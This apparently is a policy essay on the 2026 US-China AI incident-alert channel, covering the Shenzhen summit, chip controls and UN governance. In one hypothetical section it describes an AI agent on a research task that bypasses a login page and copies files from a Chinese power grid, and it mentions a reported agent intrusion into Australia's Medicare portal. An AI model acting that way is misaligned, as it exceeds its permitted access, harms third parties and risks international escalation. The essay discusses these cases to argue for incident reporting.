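| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
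| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the names, the passages are nearly identical, so officials probably worked on them together. This is some progress since May, when only the American side mentioned a protocol.

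"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference will usually not matter, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A Chinese official who understood "SI incidents" in that sense could conclude that the channel excludes an accident with an ordinary model, while an American official meant to include it. An agreed list of reportable incidents would solve this problem, whatever each side calls the technology.

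Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the civilian channel, since soldiers are likely to respond first if an AI incident looks like an attack.

### What happened in Shenzhen

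Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement mentioned neither subject. Bessent did not commit to slowing AI development, and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

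After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asked what "minimum" meant, he replied, "we didn't get into the definition", so the guardrails have no public content yet. A rule that developers must test every frontier model for help with biological weapons would be a useful guardrail, because the other government could ask to see specific test results.

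It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may count the presidents' conversation two days later as the promised exchange, but the presidents had tariffs, farm exports and Iran to discuss and are unlikely to have compared methods for testing models.

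### One alert, from start to finish

The public statements do not specify which incidents the governments must report, who will operate the channel, what an alert should contain or what the recipient should do. Officials may have settled some of this privately. They might have a good reason to keep the reporting threshold secret, since an attacker who knew it could try to stay below it. But AI companies would have to know the threshold, because they will usually be the first to learn of an incident.

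In a hypothetical case, an American company asks an experimental agent to research electricity prices. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, Beijing time, the agent gets around a login page and copies files from a Chinese power company's network, much as an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal. The American company notices six hours later and tells the US government.

Officials in Washington first have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Nobody is hurt and the power is still on, so some want to wait for a full investigation. Their Chinese counterparts would probably consider any intrusion into the electricity grid serious. On Sunday, while the officials are still debating, engineers at the power company find the intrusion themselves.

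The delay removes much of the alert's value. For example, Chinese analysts might initially consider an accident and an act of espionage equally likely. They might also think that, before China discovered the intrusion, Washington would report a real accident 60% of the time but falsely report a spying operation as an accident only 5% of the time. An early alert would then raise their estimate that it was an accident from 50% to 92%. Once China has found the intrusion, a government caught spying has a strong incentive to call it an accident. If it would do so 60% of the time, and an innocent government would report the accident 90% of the time, the same message would raise the estimate from 50% to only 60%.

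Washington finally sends its alert on Sunday evening. If the channel runs through the trade negotiators, the message may reach a tariff expert who knows nothing about computer networks and doesn't pass it on until the next morning. By then China's security services, who have not seen the alert, have told their leaders that American spies are inside the grid.

The alert itself causes further trouble. It states only that an SI system belonging to an American company has entered a network in China without permission and that an investigation is under way. It doesn't identify the network or indicate whether the agent is still active. The Chinese engineers have also found a second intrusion, actually carried out by criminals, and they reasonably assume that the Americans are responsible for both. Washington could have prevented this mistake by including the times of access, the internet addresses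 the agent used, a list of the files it copied and the time the company shut it down. None of these details would show a rival how to build the model.

China then disconnects part of the power company's network and puts a military cyber unit on alert, both sensible precautions. American intelligence notices the unit's activity, but without an agreed procedure, analysts in Washington cannot easily tell whether China is protecting itself or preparing to retaliate. If the two sides had agreed that the recipient of a warning would acknowledge it within an hour and describe its precautions, the Americans would at least have an explanation to compare with what they could see.

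Christopher LaRoche described a similar danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes' summary, LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that deep mistrust makes it easy to misinterpret an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation.

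### What would make the channel work

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. In the imagined case, one practice message a month would have revealed that alerts were going to the wrong office. The paper, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, was written just before the White House published its account, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI.

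Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum for AI risks and incidents, based partly on the 1998 maritime agreement between the two countries' militaries. They conclude from such precedents that talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The 1998 agreement is good evidence that talks can survive years of bad relations, but incidents at sea continued, so it is weak evidence that talks prevent them.

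Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. A good candidate would be a standard form for incident reports, which engineers from both countries could draft in a few weeks using invented incidents, without discussing any real model.

Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic after the Beijing summit, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Fudan CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, considers the long-term prospects promising and thinks the summit gave dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework. Tsinghua CISS is more impatient and wants both governments to act quickly and with a clear purpose. It is encouraged that leaders of AI laboratories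 in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for much more capable systems.

Talking at all is more controversial in the United States. Semafor, a news site, found in May that even supporters of a channel were wary of trusting China, while sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. It also found that the disagreement did not follow party lines.

### Talks and chip controls in the same week

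Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. It had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November, when asked about that agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service, but said China and the United States were still in contact about the summit.

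Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington had left chip controls out of its proposal. Keeping the two issues separate makes sense, because both countries need to hear about a runaway AI agent whatever they think of each other's trade policy.

Some analysts doubt that chip export controls can be kept separate from safety talks. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, responding to an Anthropic policy memo that favoured both tougher restrictions and deeper engagement on safety. Triolo argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Washington should consider loosening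 the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

November's events can be read in favour of either side. Xi still met Trump after the new restrictions, as someone who believes in negotiating from strength would predict. But the presidents were also discussing about $60 billion of trade that could qualify for lower tariffs, so Xi had good reason to attend even if he had no interest in AI safety. American pressure also did not produce a definition of the guardrails. Triolo's claim is about technical talks between specialists, the part of the agreement that has yet to appear in public.

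The export controls also give Beijing a strong reason to limit the dialogue to incidents and general principles, since disclosing how many chips it has would show Washington where to tighten the controls.

Trump's public rejection of guardrails creates a different problem. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted it with the talks. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulations that sought to control and suppress SI and would not allow them. An alert channel is compatible with this position because it does not restrict anyone's research. A binding rule about testing or training would be much harder to reconcile with it, and Chinese officials have to consider how long any guardrail would last if Trump came to see it as regulation.

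### The states outside the pair

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia with the Medicare intrusion. Like Australia, most countries have no frontier developers, but their hospitals and ministries are as exposed to a runaway agent as anyone's.

Their main forum is the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance along with the scientific panel. All member states, companies and researchers can take part. The Assembly planned the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. It lets governments compare their policies and ends in a non-binding summary by its chairs.

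China supports a central role for the UN. Its foreign ministry repeated this position in a statement on 28 September and said it was willing to continue AI talks with the United States, according to Xinhua. A central UN role suits China, which would have many friendly governments in a UN negotiation and few in an American-led one. The Trump administration opposes such a role. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

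The United States and China are so far apart that the UN dialogue is unlikely to produce rules for frontier developers, but it could help other countries get incident alerts. George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the American-Chinese mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a form for these alerts, other governments could use the UN meetings to ask to receive the same form just as quickly whenever an American or Chinese model caused trouble on their territory.

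### What they have shared so far

| Kind of information | What the governments have promised | What they have visibly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the risks of AI | Regular exchanges | Discussions in Geneva, New York and at the 2026 summits |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Humans will decide on their use | The statement itself, with no way to check it |
| Methods for testing models | An exchange that Bessent expected but China's summary did not list | Nothing |
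| AI incidents | A channel for reporting them | No alerts, and no sign yet that the channel is operating |
| Computing power, training runs and unreleased models | Nothing | Nothing |

In two and a half years, the two governments have mostly exchanged opinions. This has some value, because each now knows that the other worries about criminals and terrorists with powerful models, and a few officials on each side know whom to call. Specialists may also have shared more in private than either government admits. But either government could have made its public statements without meaning them.

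The record is better on process. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The presidents also met three times in seven months, which is more contact than the Geneva talks ever led to, although trade was the main reason for much of it.

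A real case for the channel came up within weeks of Shenzhen, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in encryption, which presumably threaten Chinese networks as well as American ones. It is not public whether the US government has told Beijing anything about them. Such a discovery may not count as an incident under the September agreement. If American officials expected to use the weaknesses themselves, they would also have had a reason to stay silent, and a definition of "incident" that left out such discoveries would make that easy.
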